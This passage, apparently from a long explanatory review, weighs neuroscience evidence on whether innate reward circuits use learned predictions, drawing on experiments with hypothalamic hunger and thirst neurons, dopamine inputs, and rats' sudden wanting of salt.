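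Another descending route does seem to produce reward. It starts in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, just behind the accumbens, and inhibits excitatory hypothalamic neurons that release glutamate. *Optogenetic and chemogenetic insights into the food addiction hypothesis* describes experiments by Jennings and colleagues in which stimulating this route made sated mice eat, while silencing it reduced eating in hungry mice. Mice also sought out the stimulation, triggered it themselves, and found the silencing aversive.

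The central amygdala has separate output pathways for different parts of a fear reaction. According to the review *Freeze for action*, its fibres to the periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, produce freezing. Its fibres to the lateral hypothalamus produce the arousal of the fight-or-flight response, and those to the lower brainstem produce opposing effects such as a slower heartbeat. Stimulating the central amygdala causes freezing, a slow heartbeat and wide pupils, and destroying it blocks both the behaviour and the bodily reactions. This resembles Byrnes's scorecard, in which each forecast goes to the circuit for one reaction.

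The route to the periaqueductal grey also takes part in hunting. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* reports that stimulating this route makes rodents chase prey, but only if prey or something resembling it is present. The descending signal therefore seems to combine with what the animal currently senses, much as Byrnes's innate circuits combine forecasts with their own information. Franklin's (2019) review describes different parts of the periaqueductal grey that serve hunting and defence, so what looks like one route may contain several channels. Signals also travel upwards, and *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible path for corrections.

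The medial prefrontal cortex sends fibres to the periaqueductal grey as well as to the hypothalamus. *The anterior cingulate cortex and its role in controlling contextual fear memory* reports an experiment in which researchers silenced the fibres from one part of this cortex to the dorsolateral periaqueductal grey, in some rodents during exposure to a cat and in others when they returned to the place where they had met it. Silencing the fibres did not change freezing in either case. This is weak evidence against a role for the cortex, because the groups had only five to nine animals and freezing depends mainly on a different part of the periaqueductal grey.

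### Inputs to dopamine neurons

A forecast must reach dopamine neurons, either directly or through an innate circuit, to affect reward learning. Researchers can use a modified rabies virus to find the cells that connect to these neurons. The virus infects the chosen neurons and spreads backwards across only one synapse.

*Neuroanatomy goes viral!* describes how Watabe-Uchida and colleagues used this method in 2012 to map inputs from the whole mouse brain to the two main groups of dopamine neurons, in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Both groups receive direct input from many more regions than researchers had expected, and in largely the same proportions. The lateral hypothalamus is one of the few exceptions, as it connects more strongly to the ventral tegmental area.

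Dopamine neurons could hardly deliver separate corrections to separate predictors if they all received the same inputs. The 2012 map grouped the neurons by location, but later studies grouped them by the regions they send fibres to and found more variety in their inputs. *Transsynaptic viral tools in neural circuit analysis*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which ventral tegmental area neurons with different targets had different inputs. *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum form an anatomically distinct subclass* (2015) also grouped dopamine neurons by target, in mice.

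In 2016, Ju Tian and colleagues recorded from neurons that send input to dopamine neurons while mice learned to expect rewards. Signals about expected and actual reward were spread over many regions, and many single neurons carried a mixture of the two. These results are consistent with predictions reaching dopamine neurons, but not with each region supplying one term of the calculation.

Rabies maps also need some caution, because the wiring they show is not all built by the genome. Bartas, Derdeyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Drug-induced changes in connectivity to midbrain dopamine cells* that drugs alter the inputs the method reveals.

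Some learning areas connect directly to dopamine neurons. *A ventral hippocampal-lateral septum pathway regulates social novelty preference* shows such a connection from the lateral septum in mice. A direct connection fits the PVLV model better than Byrnes's because it bypasses the innate step in his model, unless the dopamine neurons carry out that step themselves.

The accumbens can also influence dopamine neurons indirectly. O'Connor and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than 87 percent of the GABA neurons in the ventral tegmental area received inhibition from the accumbens. Since those neurons inhibit dopamine neurons, inhibiting them should release dopamine. In *Inhibitory Input from the Lateral Hypothalamus to the Ventral Tegmental Area*, Nieh, Vander Weele and colleagues (2016) found that GABA neurons in the hypothalamus similarly free dopamine neurons from inhibition and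 make animals more active. In *Optogenetic Activation of a Lateral Hypothalamic-Ventral Tegmental Drive-Reward Pathway*, Gigante, Benaliouad and colleagues (2016) stimulated hypothalamic fibres in the ventral tegmental area and produced both eating and reward.

Together, these links form a path from the accumbens shell through the lateral hypothalamus to dopamine neurons, with an innate circuit in the middle, as Byrnes's model requires. However, the evidence for each link comes from a different experiment, and none of them followed a single signal along the whole path.

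### The evidence for dedicated channels

Byrnes thinks the anatomy fits his proposal, though he admits he does not have "super-solid evidence either way". He cites a 2023 study in which Lischinsky and colleagues examined two small groups of amygdala cells with different embryonic origins. The groups respond in very different circumstances and connect to different downstream cells. This supports his claim that the genome can lay out separate channels, at least for these two groups, but it does not show that each group receives its own correction signal.

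Byrnes also cites a 2008 description by Heimer and colleagues of the fibres leaving the accumbens shell and the extended amygdala. These fibres spread out loosely and make countless contacts along the way, whereas those from the accumbens core run in tight bundles to a few places. Byrnes says the messy pattern is what hundreds of cell groups with hundreds of targets would look like, but a projection with no specific targets could look just as messy. Heimer and colleagues found it "exceedingly difficult to conceive of precise, definitive mechanisms" by which such outputs could organise behaviour, though they presumed there is an order that nobody can yet see.

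Byrnes bases his case for the correction signals on dopamine neurons that fire in response to unpleasant events. When a mouse gets a shock, a neuron that signals only reward prediction error should pause, but one that trains a predictor of freezing should fire, because the mouse is freezing more than predicted. Verharen and colleagues (2020) discuss dopamine neurons that respond to unpleasant events and send fibres to five regions. Byrnes places predictors of bodily reactions in four of these regions and has a separate explanation for the fifth, the tail of the striatum. The match is suggestive, but the firing could simply signal that something important has happened.

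Byrnes also used to cite a 2019 study of varied dopamine responses, but stopped after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw convinced him that the results had another explanation.

A complete wiring diagram would not show whether innate reward is computed from learned predictions. Two small parts of the lateral hypothalamus have about 500 connections with some 200 regions, so there is a route to fit almost any theory. A route also doesn't show what its signals mean. For example, stimulating shell fibres stops a mouse from licking, but the natural signal could be a prediction that the food is bad or a command to stop. A prediction should change as the animal learns what to expect, and errors should correct it. To count as an input to reward in Byrnes's sense, it should also affect reward differently when the body's needs change. Testing these points requires recordings during behaviour, such as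 those from hunger neurons in mice and dopamine neurons in singing birds.

### Does the hypothalamus learn?

Byrnes's division of the brain also requires the hypothalamus to learn little. Sharpe, Marchant and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode Reward Predictions*, challenge this. They played two ten-second sounds to hungry rats and delivered two sugar pellets right after one of them. Ordinary rats learned to wait at the food port during that sound. In other rats, the researchers used light to silence the GABA neurons of the lateral hypothalamus while the sounds played, but not when the food arrived. These rats ate the pellets as usual but responded less to the sound, even in a later test without the light. Silencing the neurons only after normal training also weakened the response. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that these neurons store the link between sound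 and food.

When they silenced only the neurons' endings in the ventral tegmental area during training, the rats learned more about the sound. They suggest that the hypothalamic signal normally reduces the dopamine response to expected food, so without it each pellet produces a large prediction error and learning continues. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Nieh and colleagues' finding that the same connection releases dopamine neurons from inhibition, though the connection may contain several types of fibre with different effects.

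Byrnes's account could still be right if the association is stored elsewhere and only passes through the hypothalamus. O'Connor and colleagues found that in mice, most of these GABA neurons receive input from the accumbens. If the accumbens holds the memory, silencing the neurons would stop the mouse from acting on it. Silencing them would also impair learning under Byrnes's rules. The predictor might receive a correction of zero instead of its own output, which would train it during every sound to predict no food.

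A finding by Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2021), in *Past experience shapes the neural circuits recruited for future learning*, makes this reply harder to defend. The same neurons had no role when inexperienced rats learned to fear a tone, but they were important for fear learning in rats that had already learned about rewards. A fixed relay should not change its role like this unless the signals it receives have changed. In a review, Hoang and Sharpe (2021) propose that the lateral hypothalamus works with the basolateral amygdala, which encodes the sensory details of rewards. If so, the memory need not lie entirely in either region.

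A second challenge concerns the dorsal premammillary nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus that helps animals escape from predators. In *Hypothalamic Control of Learned Flight Induced by Threat Imminence*, Torossian, Miranda and colleagues (2025) moved an electrified grid along a corridor towards mice, which learned to dash across it. The researchers silenced one type of cell in the nucleus with a drug during training, and later tested the mice without the drug or shocks. They repeated the experiment with a grid that stayed still, and again with a tone that came before a shock.

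| Threat | Mice (control, silenced) | Effect of silencing in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Moving grid | 13, 14 | Fewer and slower escapes, less freezing |
| Stationary grid | 8, 11 | None found |
| Tone | 9, 11 | None found |

In recordings from other mice, the activity of these cells rose as the moving grid came closer, but only after the mice had learned to fear it. The paper concludes that the nucleus helps maintain the memory of the threat or of the escape.

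The paper also offers an explanation that fits Byrnes's view better. Stimulating these cells is unpleasant for mice, so silencing them may have made the experience less unpleasant and weakened the signal that trains other regions. But mice with silenced cells behaved normally during the shocks. The cells also respond to shocks in tone training, where silencing them did not impair learning. This explanation therefore requires that a weaker training signal matter only for moving threats, which is possible in a nucleus specialised for escape.

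Torossian and colleagues also mention a 1974 experiment by Schwartz and Teitelbaum that separates teaching from storage more clearly. Rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus could not learn new taste aversions but remembered old ones. At least for taste, the hypothalamus seems to help train a memory that another region stores.

The connections onto hypothalamic neurons change with experience. *The Integrated Function of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Energy Homeostasis* (2025) reports that food restriction or a high-fat diet weakens the inhibitory link from the accumbens shell, which prolongs eating. Byrnes allows for a few adjustable settings, which could account for a general change in appetite like this, but not for a memory of one particular sound.

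Silencing neurons cannot show whether they store a memory or pass it on, because it stops both. A better test would block changes in synaptic strength in the lateral hypothalamus while letting its neurons fire. If rats still learned what the sound meant, the memory would have to be stored elsewhere. If they did not, Byrnes would have drawn the line between learning areas and innate circuits in the wrong place. Reward could still depend on learned predictions, but the hypothalamus would make some of them itself.

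## Hunger and thirst neurons that respond before eating or drinking

AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, help produce hunger. They lie in the arcuate nucleus, near the base of the brain, and are named after agouti-related protein, one of the substances they release. Researchers can record these neurons in mice that are looking for food and eating it, to see whether an innate circuit changes its output in response to a prediction alone. The neurons become more active when an animal goes without food. Switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and silencing them stops a hungry one from eating. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* notes that destroying them in adult mice has reduced eating in some experiments but not all. In another experiment, described in The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and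 eat) or should I go?*, activating about 300 of them almost completely stopped chronic pain.

Until 2015, most researchers thought these neurons measured hormones and nutrients in the blood and changed their activity slowly as the body's energy stores rose or fell.

### A fall in activity before the first bite

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) gave AgRP neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. Ten mice fasted overnight and then received a pellet of ordinary chow. The signal dropped by 37 percent, and nearly two-thirds of the drop came within 20 seconds. Video showed that 96 percent of the drop came before the first bite. The researchers had expected activity to fall gradually during the meal.

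The size of the drop depended on what the fasted mice found and whether they could reach it:

| Item | Change in the AgRP signal |
|---|---|
| Rubber stopper | +5% after 5 minutes |
| Chow | −37% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | −54% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter in a cage, visible but out of reach | −39% after 2 minutes |
| Peanut butter hidden under the floor, smell only | −12% after 1 minute, back to baseline within 8 minutes |

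Well-fed mice showed no response to chow, but peanut butter still lowered their signal by 24 percent. When the researchers took chow away from fasted mice after two minutes, activity rose again, though more than ten times as slowly as it had fallen. When they took it away after 30 minutes, activity recovered less, presumably because the mice had eaten some.

In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley, Sternson and colleagues (2015) also found that food-related cues rapidly reduce AgRP activity. The glow reflects calcium in the cells, which is only an indirect sign of firing, but electrical recordings in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* confirm that individual neurons change their firing within minutes or even seconds.

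AgRP neurons also respond to the prospect of going hungry. In *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) removed food at lights-out, when mice normally begin their heaviest eating. AgRP activity rose markedly within an hour, although blood levels of ghrelin, insulin and leptin, three hormones that signal the body's energy state, had not yet changed significantly. Removing food earlier in the day had little effect until mealtime approached.

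### How much of the forecast is learned

All of Chen and colleagues' mice responded to chow on the first trial, without training. This is weak evidence that the response is innate, because laboratory mice usually grow up eating chow. Chocolate is a better test because the mice had never encountered it, and they responded to it on the first trial too. An innate reaction to certain smells may therefore explain part of the fall in activity, although the mice could also have generalised from foods they knew. By the fourth trial the response was more than twice as fast, which suggests some learning. The review *Sense of Smell as the Central Driver of Pavlovian Appetite Behavior* attributes the fast response mainly to smell, but it assumes that the animal compares the smell with remembered ones.

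Walker and colleagues provide stronger evidence of learning. Their mice got all their food from a device that released a 20-milligram pellet each time they poked their noses into it. No genome could contain a detector for such a device, yet AgRP activity dropped sharply just before each poke. When the device stopped giving pellets, the drop before each poke became smaller and a large rise followed it.

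### Thirst neurons and the feel of water in the mouth

Thirst works differently from hunger. In *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) recorded neurons in the subfornical organ, a structure that monitors the blood and can make a mouse drink. After a night without water, these neurons were highly active. Their activity began to fall at the first lick, dropped substantially within a minute, and levelled off whenever the mouse paused. The mice stopped drinking when the neurons' activity reached its baseline, but their blood was still as concentrated as before five minutes after they got water.

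Touching the inside of the mouth with cold, dry metal reduced these neurons' activity. The sight of water had no effect, nor did cues the mice had been trained to associate with water, or several hundred licks at an empty bottle. The neurons therefore seem to respond to sensations in the mouth that normally precede a change in the blood. The genome could specify this wiring directly, without any learned predictor.

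When mice drank strongly salted water, the neurons' activity first fell, as it did with plain water, but rose again after about a minute. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that a sensor in the gullet or stomach signals how salty the liquid is. Eating dry food raised the neurons' activity within 15 minutes, before the blood became more concentrated, which helps explain why animals drink with their meals.

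These results show an innate circuit acting on an early estimate and then correcting it, but the estimate need not come from a brain area that learns. Evidence that learned predictions enter innate circuits therefore has to come from the hunger neurons or from other outputs of the thirst system. One candidate is the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes two circuits that adjust this release before the blood changes, but signals from the mouth or gut, rather than learned predictions, could again trigger an early response.

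### The route for learned cues

According to the review *Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, a learned food cue activates excitatory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus, and the response is stronger when the cue predicts more calories. These neurons excite cells in the dorsomedial hypothalamus, which inhibit the AgRP neurons. Walker and colleagues found a second input to the AgRP neurons, from a group of excitatory cells in the paraventricular hypothalamus. These cells fall quiet when food appears and become active when a search for food fails. Silencing them delayed the rise in AgRP activity after food removal by almost two hours.

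Both routes end inside the hypothalamus, which leaves open where the prediction comes from. One possible source is the insular cortex, an area that receives signals from the body's organs. *Homeostatic circuits selectively gate food cue responses in insular cortex* reports that insular neurons in hungry mice respond to pictures that predict food. The responses disappear once the mice are full and return if the researchers activate AgRP neurons. Hunger influences the insula through the thalamus and the basolateral amygdala.

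Livneh, Andermann and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, compared background activity in the insula with the body's state. As hungry or thirsty mice ate or drank, this activity gradually shifted towards the pattern typical of satisfied mice. Artificially activating hunger or thirst neurons in satisfied mice made them seek food or water, but their background activity still matched their bodies' actual state. In mice that really were hungry or thirsty, a cue for food or water briefly shifted the activity to the pattern that would follow eating or drinking. The insula thus seems to estimate the body's present state and, briefly after a cue, predict its future state.

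A cortical prediction of this kind can affect the body. Litvak, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Insular cortex predictions regulate glucose homeostasis*, found a burst of insular activity just before a meal and showed that the early release of insulin depends on it. Without the burst, blood sugar and fats were also regulated less well after the meal. This resembles Byrnes's example of digestive enzymes. The finding concerns a bodily reaction, however, and nobody has yet traced the insula's prediction to the AgRP neurons.

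### Do the recordings fit deferring and override?

In Byrnes's terms, the hunger recordings would read as follows:

1. In a fasting mouse, signals from the body keep AgRP activity high.
2. Food appears and a learned predictor forecasts a meal. The innate circuit defers to the forecast, so activity falls before any calories arrive.
3. If the mouse eats, nutrients confirm the forecast and activity stays low.
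4. If no calories arrive, the innate circuit overrides the forecast. Activity rises again, and the predictor receives a correction.

The third step has good support. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) separates a fast but short-lived effect of seeing and smelling food from a slower, lasting effect that depends on calories.

The fourth is less certain. Taking the food away also gives the mouse a reason to stop expecting a meal, so activity could rise because the prediction changed, without any override. The hidden peanut butter is more informative because its smell was still there when activity returned to baseline, but mice may get used to a smell. Chen and colleagues did not test whether repeatedly exposing mice to food they could not reach would abolish the response, as it should if the predictor is corrected.

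The best sign of a correction comes from the paraventricular cells that Walker and colleagues recorded. Early in the fast, these cells became active only after a poke failed to bring food. As the night went on, the response came earlier, until it began before the poke. Walker and colleagues suggest that the cells had come to signal a prediction that no food would arrive.

The second step needs amending because the AgRP neurons combine the forecast with the body's state. If they simply passed on the forecast, they would also respond to chow when the mouse is full, since it still recognises chow as food. Byrnes's weighted average therefore describes them better.

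### Is relief from hunger a reward?

Even if learned predictions change the activity of hunger neurons, the change may only regulate appetite. Chen and colleagues propose that the fall in activity stops a mouse from searching once it has found food. In a statement from UCSF (2015), Zachary Knight, who led the work, distinguishes this circuit from the rewarding side of food, which can make people want dessert when they are no longer hungry. He suggests that a drug acting on AgRP neurons might affect the decision to go to the grocery store more than the decision to take another bite.

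Betley and colleagues give the fall in AgRP neuron activity a larger role. Their mice avoided flavours and places that the researchers had paired with activating these neurons, and hungry mice came to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing them. On this view, hunger is an unpleasant signal and its relief teaches the animal what to seek. Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues likewise found that briefly silencing the neurons helps mice learn about a place (*Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, 2023).

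If relief is a reward, these neurons would be a clear case of reward computed from a prediction. Suppose AgRP activity is the drive in the homeostatic formula and starts at 100 in a fasting mouse. At the sight of chow it falls to 63, which gives a reward of 37 before the mouse eats. If someone removes the chow and activity returns to 100, the reward is −37, so the mouse gains nothing overall from seeing the food. This matches Byrnes's suggestion that the innate circuits reward changes in the forecast of food.

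But a mouse that gets most of its relief from finding food has little left to gain by eating it. Chen and colleagues propose that mice eat because they have learned that hunger returns if they don't. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, proposes instead that earlier activity in AgRP neurons leaves behind a lasting signal that makes food more rewarding. The researchers stimulated these neurons before giving mice food and stopped once the food was available. The mice still came to prefer the food that followed stimulation, and after a single trial they overate it. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* identifies the lasting signal as neuropeptide Y, a slow-acting substance that the same cells release.

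Thirst neurons leave no such lasting effect, and *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* argues that mice drink to end an unpleasant state. Relief may therefore be the main reward in thirst but only part of the reward in hunger. A 2018 experiment on learned overeating also suggests a larger role for food itself. In *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning*, hungry mice spent time in a distinctive place either with or without food. The researchers concluded that the place later made full mice eat mainly because of its link with food reward, and much less because it revived their hunger.

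*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Activating AgRP neurons did not by itself raise dopamine levels in the nucleus accumbens, but it made the dopamine response to food much larger and the response to cocaine smaller. Hunger could therefore be unpleasant in itself and still make eating more rewarding. Artificial activation may exaggerate the effect, because it keeps the neurons firing when the sight of food would normally quieten them. However, silencing the neurons in hungry mice also greatly reduced the dopamine response to food.

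AgRP neurons do not connect directly to dopamine neurons. Bacharach and colleagues found that activating AgRP neurons roughly halved the rate of inhibitory signals reaching dopamine neurons, and that the effect on dopamine depended on the paraventricular hypothalamus. Activating the AgRP branch to the lateral hypothalamus made mice eat more but did not significantly change their dopamine response, although that region has strong links with dopamine neurons. Dopamine mattered most at the start of a meal. Silencing dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared reduced eating over the next half hour, while silencing them from minute 10 to 15 had no effect.

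The dopamine response also depended on experience. New chocolate-flavoured pellets produced only a modest response at first, even with the AgRP neurons active, and a much larger one after the mice had eaten them. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025) likewise found that both real hunger and artificial activation of AgRP neurons selectively increased the response of dopamine neurons to a learned cue for food.

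In both experiments, the dopamine signal depended on both what the mouse had learned and what its body seemed to need, as in Byrnes's example of the thirsty person and the bottle of water. The mice had eaten both when hungry and when full, so an ordinary value function could give the same result by storing a separate value for food in each state. To rule out that explanation, researchers need an animal with a bodily need it has never felt before, and a cue whose outcome it has never had reason to like.

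## Rats that want salt they have only known as disgusting

The need for salt meets both conditions. Laboratory feed contains plenty of sodium, so a rat can grow up without running short of it. A rat with enough sodium finds very salty water disgusting. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested whether a cue for this taste could become attractive to rats that had never had a reason to like the taste.

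### A lever that predicted salt

The researchers fitted 12 female rats with a small tube that delivered liquid into the mouth. From time to time, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and the rats then always received a 9 percent salt solution, three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, predicted sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. Pressing the levers did not change what the rats received. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes staying pressed against the far wall.

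After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, two drugs that mimic the hormonal signals of severe sodium shortage. The rats then saw the levers again, but no liquid followed.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and began grasping, sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the control lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. More than 80 percent of them also responded to the salt lever with the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good.

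The researchers gave the rats the salt solution again only after this. The rats showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier day and less than half as many signs of disgust. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the 9 percent solution since the test day.

Twelve rats in one laboratory is a small sample, but older experiments are consistent with the result. For example, rats short of sodium drink more of an almond or banana flavour they previously tasted with salt.

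In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. Compared with rats in a normal state, rats that needed salt and saw the lever had about 1,700 percent more Fos in the front of the accumbens shell. The increase was over 600 percent in the front of the ventral pallidum and over 450 percent in the ventral tegmental area. Salt need without the lever had smaller effects in fewer regions.

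The paper lists no group that saw the lever without needing salt, so the Fos results do not show that both the lever and the need were necessary. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes recordings that help fill this gap. While rats had enough sodium, neurons in the ventral pallidum fired strongly to a tone that predicted sugar but not to one that predicted salt. Once the rats needed salt, but before they had tasted it again, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone. As Dayan and Berridge point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014), a rat cannot walk up to a tone, so approach movements do not explain the firing.

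### Why one stored value is not enough

Suppose training leaves the salt lever with a stored value of −1. Under the temporal-difference rule, this value can change only when the rat meets the lever again, so it is still −1 at the start of the test and the rat should back away. Each time the lever appears without salt during the test, the value moves towards 0 but never past it, so the aversion can only weaken.

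Storing a separate value for each bodily state could explain the dopamine results in hungry mice, but not why these rats want salt. The rats have never seen the lever while short of sodium, and their closest experience gives a value of −1.

The switch makes sense if the brain stores what the lever predicts and, when the lever appears, works out how good that is. Let the forecast of salt be 1 for the salt lever and 0 for the other two. Let the need for salt be −1 when the rat has enough sodium and +1 when it has too little. The product of the two is −1 for the salt lever before the injections and +1 afterwards, without new learning. The product is 0 for the other two levers in both states, which fits the rats' unchanged behaviour towards them.

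Stored predictions can explain the rats' sudden switch if there is a separate prediction for each kind of reward. The model in *Reward Bases* (2024) learns such predictions, weights each one by the body's current needs, and reproduces the switch. However, if the rats had really never needed salt, they could not have learned to give salt more weight when sodium is low, so the genome must supply that rule.

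### Thirsty rats that did not switch

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found what looks like the opposite result. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for dry food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Only the sugar water relieves thirst, yet the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

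Other rats first had sessions in which they were given pellets and sugar water, with no lever or chain. Rats that had these sessions while thirsty later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, but those that had them while hungry did not. It seems that the rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they would work for it when thirsty. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

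In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes explains both results by describing two ways a change in the body can make a thought more or less appealing. This explanation replaces his 2020 interpretation of the salt experiment, which he has since withdrawn.

The first route is through the valence guess. The predictor receives signals of thirst along with the rest of the thought, so it can learn from experience that sugar water is good when the rat is thirsty. If the rat later learns that a lever brings sugar water, the thought of pressing it while thirsty gets a high valence guess, and the innate circuits use that guess as the valence.

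The second route uses the visceral predictions. The salt lever triggers the same prediction of a salty taste whether or not the rat needs salt. When sodium is low, the innate circuits respond differently to this prediction and override the valence with a positive signal. This route works even if the rat has never been low on sodium before.

Neither group of untrained rats could use the first route. Byrnes concludes that a forecast of salt reached the innate circuits in the salt experiment, but no forecast of drinking reached them in the thirsty rats. If so, the thirsty rats' brains had all the necessary information, but it was split between two places. The learning areas had learned that sugar water was coming, and the rule that drinking is good when thirsty was built into the innate circuits.

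### Delay, levers and flaps

Byrnes's main explanation for the difference is delay. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew. A rat that pressed for sugar water had to walk to a dispenser, push open a flap and start drinking. Byrnes proposes that visceral predictions become very weak when time, distractions or extra steps come before the outcome, while the valence guess extends much further ahead. He estimates that the valence guess takes up perhaps 20 percent of the striatum and related structures in rodents, and each visceral predictor only a tiny fraction of a percent.

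An accidental finding supports him. In a 1992 study, Balleine noticed that pressing the lever and opening the flap followed different rules:

| Training | Test | Lever | Flap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Full | Pressed often | Seldom opened |
| Full | Hungry | Pressed slowly | Opened often |

The rats' use of the flap, which was one step from the food, depended on how hungry they were during the test, while their use of the lever, several steps away, depended on how hungry they had been during training. The smell of food behind the flap could explain this difference, but according to Byrnes, a more systematic study in 1995 confirmed that incentive learning matters more for distant outcomes. Dayan and Berridge report a similar pattern for cues. A change in an outcome's worth immediately affects responses to a cue that directly precedes it, but has less effect on responses to a cue linked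 to the outcome only through another cue.

Dickinson experienced the effect himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon, and he felt sick only when he got close to the stalls. The thought of watermelon still had a good valence until the fruit was near enough to trigger a prediction of nausea. In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified this case. He wrote that after gagging on the second watermelon, Dickinson would probably have felt his stomach turn just thinking about one, so some human visceral predictions must also respond to thoughts of food that isn't nearby.

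A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas looks at first like a counterexample. Rats immediately pressed a lever more when they first became short of sodium, even though they had to walk to their drink. In Byrnes's simplified description, one door led to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, the lever opened the salt door and the water door opened by itself. For the others, this was reversed. When the researchers sealed the doors and induced a need for salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often, whichever door it had opened. Rats that had tasted more salt water in the cage pressed more.

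The rats were therefore not pressing because they expected the lever to bring salt. Byrnes suggests that the cage triggered a weak forecast of salt, because the rats had tasted salt there without any delay. The resulting positive valence encouraged whatever they were thinking of doing, and the lever was an obvious thing to try. This explains the equal pressing well, but he could also have explained a difference between the groups by saying that the forecast reached slightly further back in time. His explanation therefore needs an independent measure of how quickly visceral predictions fade.

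Dayan and Berridge discuss an explanation for incentive learning, from a 2005 paper by Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan, that does not rely on delay. A thirsty rat may be able to work out that sugar water is now worth more, but it is unsure of the answer because the state is new. A habit learned while hungry doesn't have this uncertainty, so it controls the rat's behavior until the rat has tasted the drink while thirsty. A prediction that does not involve the rat's own action may be less uncertain, which would explain why the salt lever had an immediate effect.

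### Could mild salt need have taught them?

Byrnes concedes that the salt rats might have used the first route. They were probably a little short of sodium now and then, and their feed probably tasted slightly salty, so their valence guess could have learned that salty things are good when sodium is low and extended that rule to the lever.

This has happened in a similar experiment. When Shipley and Colwill repeated the thirst experiment in 1996 with weaker sugar water, the rats did favour the lever without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine later confirmed the result and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk while thirsty.

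Byrnes does not think this explains the salt result, and the sugar experiments give some reason to agree. The rats in those experiments did not apply what they knew about water to strong sugar water. The salt rats would have had to apply what they learned from faintly salty feed to a solution three times as salty as seawater, despite having found that solution disgusting 50 times.

### Incentive salience

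Zhang and colleagues explain the switch through incentive salience, the quality that makes a cue attract attention and approach. They distinguish this "wanting" from the pleasure of the reward and from the cue's stored value. A factor κ (kappa), which reflects the body's current state, changes the wanting each time the animal meets the cue. The model has two versions:

- multiplying: wanting = κ × r + γV(s′)
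- adding: wanting = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned value of the immediate reward, and V(s′) is the stored value of what comes next. When κ is 1, both versions give the stored value. The first version multiplies r by κ, which is always positive, so it cannot turn disgust into attraction. If r is −1, nothing follows it and κ is 7.4, the first version gives −7.4, so the rat should avoid the lever even more. The second version adds the natural logarithm of κ, which is about 2, and gives −1 + 2 = +1.

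A negative multiplier would also change the sign, but it would reverse the order of preferences. Suppose three salt solutions have values of −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting one the most wanted. Adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the order the same.

Each appetite has its own κ, so a need for salt can change the value of the salt lever without affecting the sugar lever. Dayan and Berridge object that the brain must already know which outcome a lever predicts to apply the right κ, and a stored value does not contain that information. They think the equation describes the switch but does not explain how the brain produces it. Berridge co-wrote both papers, and Zhang and colleagues present their model as only a small step.

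The model resembles Byrnes's second route in combining something learned with the state of the body at the moment the cue appears. But Zhang and colleagues place a "firewall" between motivation and learning, so the lever's stored value stays negative even while the rat is chewing on it. In Byrnes's model, the positive signal also trains the valence guess, as any reward would. If the firewall exists, the rats' behaviour shows that forecasts affect motivation but doesn't show that they produce reward.

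### Predicting the outcome with a model

Dayan and Berridge propose that the rats used a learned model of the world in which salt follows the lever, and that their brains evaluated salt according to the body's present state. This explains why only the rats' response to the salt lever changed. But the rats' memories of strong salt were all unpleasant, so the brain also needs a way to assign a good value to salt in a state the rat has never been in. They say that nobody has yet given a complete algorithm for this, and suggest that some of it may be preprogrammed.

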